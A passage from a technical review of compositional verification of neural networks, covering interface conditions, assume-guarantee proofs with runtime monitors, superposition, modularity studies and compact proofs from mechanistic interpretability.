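c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b),

and the network answers "class 1" if c is greater than d. Five test inputs give:

| Input | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

In this table, the pattern "a on, b off" always goes with class 1, while "a on, b on" goes with both classes. A decision tree, a standard learning method that separates examples by a series of yes/no questions, finds such patterns automatically. This pattern is also easy to prove, because if b is 0 and a is positive, then c is 0.5a, which is positive, and d is 0.

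Once a verifier has proved a learned pattern, the pattern can serve as an interface condition. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties of one ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each property required the network to report "clear of conflict" for a certain range of positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Learning the decision trees from 384,221 inputs took about 45 seconds per layer, and the same pattern in the fifth layer was the best for all three properties.

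The method worked as planned for one property. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove it on the undivided network. With the pattern, it took 5 minutes to prove that the pattern implies the right answer and 2 minutes to prove that every permitted input follows the pattern. But the decision tree's pattern was too weak, and Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons as on or off. The stronger pattern works because the permitted inputs all switch those 48 neurons the same way, and each fixed ReLU leaves the verifier fewer cases to check.

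For the other two properties, no single pattern covered all the permitted inputs. The best one covered 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in the permitted region for the first property and 256 of 441 for the second. Gopinath and colleagues therefore divided the inputs into many smaller regions and checked them in parallel. On the first property, Reluplex alone had found no answer within a 12-hour limit. The parallel checks took an hour for the part that the pattern covered, and the slowest check on the remainder took 2 hours 10 minutes. On the second, Reluplex alone took about 5 hours, and the two stages took 6 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes. These are elapsed times, not total computation. This procedure also splits the problem by cases, as branch and bound does, so only one of the three proofs really used an interface condition. The best current verifiers no longer need to cut networks of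 this size.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a newer version of the tool whose patterns can also set limits on a neuron's value. They tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and ends in two fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. In the 32-neuron layer, one learned pattern predicted the digit 2. On new images, the pattern was right 95% of the time when it applied, but it covered only 18% of the 2s. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that images following the pattern could not be classified as any of six other digits, but ran out of time on the remaining three.

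Marabou proved a pattern for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that pattern is in the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, so it means little more than that the score for 5 is high and the other scores are not. Both attempts also restricted the inputs to a box around the training images that follow the pattern. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, ending with a single image, so a successful run may prove very little.

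Duong and colleagues object that the original method needs training data and a person to choose the layer, and that it doesn't support ResNets. An advantage of the method is that one pattern can serve several proofs, as the fifth-layer pattern did in part for all three ACAS Xu properties.

### Assuming the condition and monitoring it

Some networks are too large for any verifier to prove what their early layers guarantee. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) left out this part of the proof in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and suggests the next point and direction for the car to follow. One property they wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

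Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so researchers trained a small extra network to recognise right bends from the values of neurons in one of the last layers. The verifier then only has to consider the layers after that one. It looks for neuron values that make the extra network detect a right bend and the main network steer far left.

If the neurons could take any values, the verifier would find violations that no real image causes. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on these images, they assumed that it always stays in that range. These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Such limits help when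 two neurons rise and fall together. They would not help with the two neurons that compute an absolute value, because the pair that never occurs, p = q = 1, has a difference of 0, which the limits allow.

In the terms of the assume-guarantee rule, this proves ⟨I, M2, G⟩ and assumes that the early layers always satisfy I. The assumption may be false for a new image, so while the car drives, a monitor must compare the neuron values for every image with the recorded limits and raise a warning if any value is outside them. The comparison takes little computation, since the network calculates those values anyway. A warning means the proof doesn't apply to that image, so the car needs some other safe source of directions. Audi's network was a standby for the main system, so a warning could leave the car without a backup.

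With these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on a right bend, and they suspected the network itself was the reason. Their training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, and they don't report how often the monitor would raise warnings on other roads.

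The proof also depends on the extra network, which the monitor does not check. If that network fails to recognise a right bend, the proof doesn't cover the image. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee with a statistical one, which holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the extra network misses it. For some properties they couldn't train a usable extra network. One meant to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did hardly better than a coin toss. They attribute this to the last layers keeping only what the network needs for its output. A late cut leaves a small block to verify, but the information that a specification refers to may already be gone.

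### Two networks in sequence

Some systems are already divided into blocks because one network passes its output to another, but verifiers usually merge the networks. CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List, translates a property written by an engineer into queries for several verifiers. When the property involves two networks, CAISAR merges them into one. The test property in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) was that changing each input of the first network by at most 0.01 never changes the second network's answer.

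nnenum and PyRAT gave no answer within an hour. A third tool, maraboupy, reported that the property is false, most likely because it found a counterexample. This answer is doubtful because, elsewhere in the study, maraboupy wrongly reported counterexamples to three true ACAS Xu properties after CAISAR had added input and output rescaling steps to the networks.

Those added steps are only simple arithmetic, but they also slowed other verifiers. PyRAT proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties on the original networks, but after the change it ran out of time on four of those six. Merging two whole networks enlarges a problem far more than a few rescaling steps do. Alberti and colleagues did not try an interface condition between the two networks, so their test doesn't show whether cutting would have helped.

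Until recently VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, couldn't express such a condition. The language, which the annual competition uses, originally allowed statements only about the inputs and outputs of a single network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) argue in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging networks was an unsatisfactory workaround, because a verifier can't reuse bounds between two copies of the same network once they are merged, and because the merged file is not the one that runs in the real system.

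*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that allows several networks in one problem and can refer to the values in a hidden layer. An engineer can now write both queries of an assume-guarantee proof for a single network. The first checks whether some permitted input produces hidden values that violate the interface condition. The second checks whether some input produces hidden values that satisfy the condition but an output that violates the property. If neither input exists, the property holds.

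In this language, a hidden value always comes from a real input. A verifier may ignore the early layers when answering the second query, and any proof it finds that way is still valid. But to report a counterexample, it must give an input that produces those hidden values, which CoVeNN can't do.

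## Do trained networks contain separable, meaningful parts?

The interface conditions that CoVeNN finds are lists of numerical ranges. Each list applies to one property on one region of inputs, and an engineer can't learn from it what the first block is for. But training might produce parts with identifiable roles even though nobody assigns them. An engineer who found such parts could write short conditions about them, as Dardik and Kang did for two-phase commit.

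### Three features in two neurons

Researchers often describe a network's hidden values in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a picture contains a floppy ear. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. In a distributed representation, each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

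Spreading features across neurons does little harm by itself. Suppose two neurons hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, where a and b are the strengths of two features. Neither neuron represents a single feature, but the next layer can recover both exactly. Adding or subtracting the two values and dividing by √2 gives a or b, respectively. An engineer who knew this encoding could still write a condition about a alone.

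The trouble starts when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose part of a driving network has to pass on three features, a pedestrian (p), a cyclist (c) and a red light (r), each with a strength between 0 and 1, through two neurons:

n1 = p/2 + c/2 − r and n2 = (√3/2)(p − c).

Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two neurons, and the three directions are 120° apart. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the same triangle for the concepts rock, paper and scissors. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the point (n1, n2) lies along that feature's direction. For the pedestrian this gives

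n1/2 + (√3/2)·n2 = p − c/2 − r/2,

followed by a ReLU, which turns negative values into 0. The other two readings have the same form.

| What is on the road | n1, n2 | Pedestrian, cyclist and red light as read |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.5, 0.87 | 1, 0, 0 |
| pedestrian and cyclist | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| pedestrian, cyclist and red light | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when at most one feature is present. When all three are present, the two neurons have the same values as for an empty road, so every later layer produces the same output in both cases.

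Now suppose the second block brakes whenever the pedestrian reading is above 0.6. That block is easy to verify, but the first block must guarantee a reading above 0.6 whenever there is a pedestrian. With p = 1, this holds only if c + r is less than 0.8, so the guarantee about pedestrians also depends on cyclists and traffic lights. Assuming that at most one feature is present would be sufficient, but that assumption is false on many streets. Interval bounds on the two neurons also can't express it. They allow n1 = −1 and n2 = 0.87, a pair that no single feature produces, where the pedestrian reading is 0.25 and the red light reading is 1.

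Networks can learn to store more features than they have hidden numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features, two hidden numbers and every feature usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so storing an extra one reduces the reconstruction error more than occasional interference between features increases it.

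Larger networks have the same incentive. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, and that the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers. They give the general form of the pedestrian reading. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, then

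reading of feature j = a_j + the sum, over every other feature i, of a_i (v_j · v_i).

Everything after a_j is interference. On ordinary inputs most strengths are 0 and the sum is small, but a proof has to cover the worst permitted input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also makes this distinction, and its experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 support the idea that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks and found that attack perturbations pointed almost exactly in the direction predicted from the geometry of the features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction). They saw the same pattern in vision transformers, mostly after inserting a narrow layer to force superposition. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of such attacks.

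### Parts without specifications

Even if a part of a network could be isolated, someone would still need to specify what it should do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and judge that writing formal specifications for learned components is hard and perhaps impossible. They also note that engineers have theories of compositional design for digital circuits and embedded systems but not for AI-based systems. These two gaps are connected because a triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ needs a guarantee G, and if nobody can state G for one component, it can't be used as the assumption A for the next.

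They advise specifying the whole system instead. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is precise and doesn't mention the component that learned to recognise objects. For testing that component, they think a "likely specification" inferred from its behaviour could be enough. The taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues went further and worked out what the network must do to keep the plane safe, which is harder to do for a hidden layer.

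The assume-guarantee rule doesn't require a condition to mean anything to people, which weakens the argument in one respect. CoVeNN's ranges are valid guarantees even though nobody can interpret them. But an engineer can write a meaningful condition once and keep it after retraining, as with the crosswind car, while a verifier has to compute ranges again for every network and every region of inputs.

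In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent twenty years on formal methods, argues that current AI systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do. He calls a system compositional if one can understand it from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. He calls its behaviour emergent if neither the formula for each neuron nor the wiring does much to explain the whole. By these informal definitions, he writes, the two are "almost exact opposites". He concludes that engineers can't develop, reuse or test current AI systems in parts. They can only test the whole, and those tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs. He considers it irresponsible to use such systems in serious applications, except as limited components whose errors something else can reliably catch. He would welcome a way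 to make neural networks compositional, "hard as it appears".

Part of Boiten's claim is too strong, because CoVeNN's proofs show that a verifier can check a network in blocks even if the blocks have no identifiable roles. His description fits large language models better, since nobody has proved comparable properties of them, whole or in pieces. Researchers can test his separate claim about internal structure by experiment.

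### Evidence of modularity

The usual experiment is to disable some neurons or weights and measure which abilities get worse. If disabling one set harms ability A but not B, and disabling another set harms B but not A, the two abilities rely on at least partly separate parts of the network.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image and language models to pick the odd one out of four examples. In one task, three of the images showed two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only the combination. To find out which, they froze the trained weights and searched for a small subset that could judge "inside" but not "touching". Then they deleted that subset and checked whether the remaining weights could still judge "touching". Many models contained such subnetworks,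 though most did not divide the task perfectly.

In large language models the evidence is stronger. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its value between the two problems by the effect of a small change in that value on the answer. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for a task, replaced their values with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured the loss of accuracy on all the other tasks:

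| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the split between language and everything else, so the finer division among domains probably reflects ability and not just vocabulary.

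Some abilities share parts. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that disabling the neurons a language model uses to reason about other people's beliefs also harms its ability to understand what speakers imply and to keep track of objects.

A network can also have parts when no individual neuron belongs to one. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such parts after applying a linear map to the hidden values, as in the example with a and b. In a recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they tried to separate responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus from judging which of two stimuli is stronger. On their index of separation, sorting the neurons into two groups scored 0.00, a rotation followed by sorting scored 0.37, and a general linear map scored 0.47. In the image model Swin-Base, they separated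 content from style. After the linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content part, compared with 1.1 times without the map. For the vision and language models, they only compared neighbours and did not disable anything, so the causal evidence comes from the recurrent networks.

A verifier could use a map like this with little extra computation. In a fully connected network, it can combine the inverse of the map with the linear step that begins the next layer, so the interface condition could set ranges for the separated coordinates instead of the neurons. Saha and colleagues did not test whether this gives tighter bounds.

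None of these results supplies a triple. The average loss of 2.5% across domains in Han and colleagues' study shows that the machinery is mostly separate on test questions, but a proof would need an effect of exactly zero, or a bound on the effect, for every permitted input. Their test also does not show what the other 99.9% of the neurons contribute. The neurons for the four domains are largely different, but they sit mostly in the same middle and late layers, so splitting the network between two of those layers would split all four groups.

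### A test for decomposable classifiers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a definition of when a trained classifier splits into meaningful parts. It concerns a set of smaller networks cut out of the original, whose combined answer stands in for the original's answer, and it has two requirements:

- **Agreement near the decision boundary.** The boundary is where a tiny change to the input can change the answer. Among inputs close to it, the combined answer may differ from the original's on at most 10%.
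- **Separate structure.** Each component must drop at least 30% of the original's units (neurons or channels). For any two components, the units they share may make up at most 50% of the units that either one uses.

The parts need to be both separable and meaningful. Fourteen identical copies of a network would agree with it perfectly without dividing it into parts, while random fragments would be separate but useless.

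The method starts with one full copy of the network for each class, which outputs that class's score. It keeps the weights frozen and learns a mask for each copy, which switches each unit on or off. Training rewards a mask for correct answers and for switching units off, with a target of half the units. The training inputs include some very close to the decision boundary. To make one, the method finds a perturbation that changes the answer, then repeatedly halves the gap between the original and perturbed inputs, always keeping a pair with different answers. The combined classifier picks the class whose masked copy gives the highest score.

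Lee and colleagues applied this to a small version of the language model BERT on two tasks: DBPedia, which has 14 categories of text, and AG News, which has four. They tested agreement on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margin, the gap between the two highest scores. They also tried two existing pruning methods, Wanda and MI pruning:

| Task and method | Disagreement (limit 10%) | Largest overlap (limit 50%) | Passes? |
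|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned masks | 5.2% | 36% | yes |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3% | 40% | no |
| DBPedia, learned masks that start from the largest weights | 12.7% | 92% | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 99% | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole units | 38.0% | 99% | no |
| DBPedia, MI pruning on whole units | 34.9% | 87% | no |

The image models, a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, failed in every configuration. Masks on whole units changed too many answers, and masks on single weights preserved the answers only by keeping nearly the same weights for every class.

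Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed and that image models are hard to decompose. Support for the first conclusion is thin, since it held on only one of two language tasks and the same BERT architecture was tested on both. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in more than the number of classes. The second conclusion fits what Saha and colleagues found, but masks can only find parts made of whole units or weights. In Swin-Base, content and style were inseparable at that level but separable after a linear map. The failures therefore show that the tested image models lack class-specific sets of neurons, though the models may still have other kinds of parts.

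The masks that passed, with their 36% overlap, are also only about as separate as random ones. Two masks that each keep a random half of the units share a quarter of them and together use three quarters, an overlap of 33%. With 14 components of half size, the average overlap can't be lower than 30%, because the average unit has to belong to seven components. The 36% overlap rules out the nearly identical components that Wanda produced, but it doesn't show that each class has neurons of its own.

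The agreement figure is also an average for the combined classifier. Disagreement for individual components ranged from 1.7% for the best class to 51% for the worst. Lee and colleagues reply that the definition concerns the combined answer, in which other components can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for a classifier, but compositional verification depends on being able to trust each part on its own.

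### Does agreement on a sample carry over?

Nobody can compute the distance to the decision boundary for a large network, which is why the experiments use small margins instead. Lee and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement measured on small-margin inputs differs from the true disagreement near the boundary by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

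where n is the size of the whole sample.

The theorem doesn't follow from the proof, and it is false as stated. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample can differ from the average of its population. Here the averages belong to different populations, since an input can have a small margin and still lie far from the boundary.

Testing a decomposed classifier on the inputs with the smallest margin can miss its errors near the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier has one input x and two classes, and the margin of class 1 over class 2 is 10x for x up to 1, then falls linearly to 0.1 at x = 100. The boundary is at x = 0. If half of all inputs are at x = 1 and half are at x = 100, the inputs within distance 1 of the boundary are those at x = 1, where the margin is 10, but the inputs with the smallest margin are those at x = 100. If the decomposed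 classifier is wrong at x = 1 and right at x = 100, the disagreement measured on the smallest-margin inputs is 0%, while the true disagreement within distance 1 of the boundary is 100%, however large the sample.

The formula also uses the size of the whole sample, although the average includes only small-margin inputs. The reported results avoid this mistake. Their error allowances, 1.15 percentage points for DBPedia and 3.5 for AG News, correspond to about 14,000 and 1,520 texts, a fifth of each dataset's standard test set. The evidence therefore supports the more modest claim that, with 95% confidence, the decomposed DBPedia classifier disagrees with the original on at most 6.4% of small-margin texts drawn from the same source. This statistical estimate gives no guarantee for any particular text.

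### Would such components help a verifier?

The paper's introduction says that decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification. However, the paper reports no verification experiment, and its closing sections leave the connection between decomposition and verification to future work.

The components would need a different kind of proof from CoVeNN's blocks because the components run side by side from input to output, with no interface condition passing between them. To prove that the answer stays "class 3" throughout a region of inputs, a verifier could look for a threshold T, then prove separately that the class 3 component always scores above T and that each of the other 13 always scores below it. Each proof involves a network with half the original's units. But if all the scores rise and fall together across the region, no single T works, and the verifier has to compare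 components in pairs. Each pair has as many units in total as the original network.

Such a proof would also apply only to the decomposed classifier, not the original. Extending it to the original would require proving that the two agree on every input in the region, and their measured disagreement of 5.2% shows that they sometimes differ. An engineer could avoid this step by deploying the 14 components instead of the original, but that would mean running about seven times as many units.

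## Can knowing a network's mechanism shorten the proof?

Lee and colleagues searched for separate parts without asking how a network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer a trained network to find the algorithm that its weights carry out. If they succeed, the steps of the algorithm could serve as the parts in a proof, and understanding each step could supply the guarantee that nobody specified in advance.

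### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences correctly. The goal was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy without running every sequence. The bound covers all possible inputs, whereas local robustness concerns small regions around chosen ones.

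Each proof combines a general argument, which holds for any weights, with a calculation on the weights of one network. The argument shows that the calculation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. Because the argument is short and the same for every network, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The transformer has one layer and no ReLUs. It gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and returns the answer with the highest. The scores come from three paths:

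- The attention path assigns a weight to each number in the sequence. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
- The copying path turns each number into a list of 64 scores. The network averages the four lists using the attention weights.
- The direct path adds another list of 64 scores, which depends only on the last number in the sequence.

The trained weights follow a simple algorithm. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Copying a number puts its own score about 22 points above the others on average, while the direct path contributes only about 2.5 points. For the sequence 50, 49, 10, 20, these averages give 50 about 77% of the attention and 49 about 23%, so 50 scores highest by a wide margin. The margin is much smaller for 50, 49, 49, 49, because the three 49s together get 47% of the attention. There, 50 leads by only about 1.5 points, which the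 direct path could overturn.

### Checking fewer sequences

The three paths make it possible to skip most of the sequences. Fix the largest number, the last number and a wrong answer w. Let d be the lead that the direct path gives w over the right answer, and let c1 to c4 be the leads that w gets from copying each of the four numbers. With attention weights α1 to α4, the total lead of w is

d + α1c1 + α2c2 + α3c3 + α4c4.

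Each weight is e^s, where s is that number's attention score, divided by the sum of the four such terms. Multiplying the lead by this sum doesn't change its sign, because the sum is positive, and it gives

e^s1 (d + c1) + e^s2 (d + c2) + e^s3 (d + c3) + e^s4 (d + c4).

Each term now depends on only one of the four numbers. Take the sequence 50, 10, 30, 20. Its total is exactly the average of the totals for 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. If w loses in both of those sequences, both totals are negative, and so is their average. The network is therefore right on the original sequence whenever it is right on the two simpler ones. (The order of the numbers also has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order.)

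So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these, each with a few variants for how often the third number appears, compared with 16.8 million possible sequences. Each check also takes less computation, because the computer can calculate the tables for the three paths once and then look values up. The saving grows with sequence length, because each extra number multiplies the possible sequences by 64, while the computation for the shorter check grows only with the square of the length.

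| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| run every sequence | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| three paths, at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| three paths, worst cases taken separately | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| the same, with attention and direct path also simplified | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| the same, with the strongest simplification tried | 2^21 | 28.3% |

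Reducing the proof from 2^47 to 2^25 operations depends little on reverse engineering, because the averaging argument works for any transformer with one attention layer and no ReLUs, whatever its weights. Knowing the weights mainly helps justify ignoring the order, since a proof that assumed the worst order would fail if order mattered much. The learned algorithm is essential only in the last three rows of the table, where using it reduces the number of operations by a further factor of 16 and the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points or more.

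### What the shorter proofs lose

A proof that uses fewer than 2^25 operations cannot loop over three quantities at once. For example, whether the direct path can overturn the copying path depends on the largest number, the last number and the wrong answer. The shorter proofs first find the direct path's worst effect over all possible last numbers, then combine that worst case with the copying path.

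Taking each path's worst case separately loses the relationships between paths, as interval bounds do. Suppose one path contributes 10y and another contributes −10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. Their sum is z, which is at least 0. But the lowest value of the first path is 0 and the lowest value of the second is −10, so separate worst cases give a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the second path's average over z, which is −10y + 0.5, into the first path. The first path is then always 0.5 and the second is z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the bound becomes 0, the true minimum. Without this adjustment, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

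The adjustment helps because the second path varies a lot with y and only a little with z, which one learns by studying the network. Gross and colleagues found that, across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Several strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely. For the copying path, they found no shorter way to check it than to compute its whole table.

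### Compounding structureless errors

An explanation of a trained network is never exact, and whatever it leaves out looks like noise. The attention table in these transformers is the product of four matrices. One dominant pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error. A still shorter proof would avoid multiplying the matrices by replacing each one with its own dominant pattern and bounding how the four errors combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

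A small example shows how this happens. Suppose one step of a calculation takes 100 numbers of size 1, multiplies each by an error weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds the results. If the signs follow no pattern, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1. If all the signs happen to line up, the sum is 10. Someone who has only the sizes of the weights must allow for 10. Now feed 100 such sums into a second step of the same kind, and continue:

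| Steps | Typical size of the error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 |

If the right answer leads by 50 points, the proof fails at the second step, even though the real error stays far below 50. Multiplying the matrices together would show that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.

Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. In the twenty rotations, a condition on the distance from the origin stopped the growth, but there is no such condition for random-looking errors. Interference from superposition probably adds to these errors.

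### Adding and rearranging

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty in ordinary verification. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLUs. It adds two numbers modulo 59, which means it returns the remainder of their sum after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had checked what the ReLU layer does only by running it on every input.

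Each neuron in the layer has a preferred angle φ. It responds most when the input angle matches φ, and it raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. The preferred angles spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

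where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

This explanation makes the layer's error quick to bound. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and position. One pass over the 512 neurons therefore gives a bound that holds for every input. For the four values of k that the network uses, the proved bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for the cancellation. Their result also covers only one layer's output and doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

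Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees on accuracy for networks with ReLUs. Their task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible inputs. The explanation they propose has a symmetry, which makes the right answer's lead over the others the same for every input. Their verifier uses this in three steps:

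- It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
- It runs that network once to find the lead.
- It bounds how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the difference is smaller than the lead, the trained network must be right.

As in CoVeNN, a bad guess can't produce a false proof. A wrong explanation lowers the bound, because it makes the idealised network differ too much from the trained one. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and proved nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the trained weights visibly did not fit the explanation. For the 55 networks whose weights did fit, the average bound was 91.7%.

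The proofs also helped to judge between two conflicting accounts of these networks by earlier groups of researchers. When Wu and colleagues turned the coset account, one of the two, into a verifier, it proved nothing about any of the 100 networks. The account's supporters had tested it by altering parts of a network and had observed the expected effects, but Wu and colleagues saw similar effects in a network for which the account can't be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call compact proofs a promising way to assess explanations, though Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a correct explanation may have been translated poorly into a proof.

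### Certifying that a circuit matches its network

All these networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can run them on every one. For image classifiers, researchers usually have the more modest aim of finding a circuit, a subgraph that they believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test it, they replace the values of all the other neurons with constants, often 0, and check whether the output stays nearly the same on some sample inputs.

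A circuit that matches the full network on sampled inputs can stop matching it when those inputs change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region. An ordinary verifier handles one network at a time, so they combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network that gives both the same input. The verifier then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in that region.

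Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to delete one component at a time, which is a neuron or, in most of the networks, a convolutional filter. After each trial deletion, α,β-CROWN attempts the proof, and the deletion stands only if the proof succeeds. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with tests on sample inputs in place of proofs, and then checked how many of the resulting circuits hold over the whole region:

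| Images | Circuits from sampling: size | Share that hold over the region | Time | Certified circuits: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 50 min |
| handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 10 min |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 17 min |
| taxiway (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits hold by construction and need only a few more components. Most circuits that pass the usual tests would therefore be unreliable as parts of a proof.

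Hadad and colleagues also address the objection that a constant such as 0 may be a value a neuron never takes in the real network, so agreement with the other neurons set to 0 may not mean much. Their second guarantee lets the other neurons take any values that inputs from a region can produce, and requires the circuit to stay within δ for all of them. This resembles an assume-guarantee triple, with the reachable values as the assumption about the circuit's surroundings. The guarantee covers only a finite list of inputs to the circuit itself. On CIFAR-10, 46% of circuits found with zeros and 33% of those found with average values met this standard. Finding each certified circuit took about 90 minutes.

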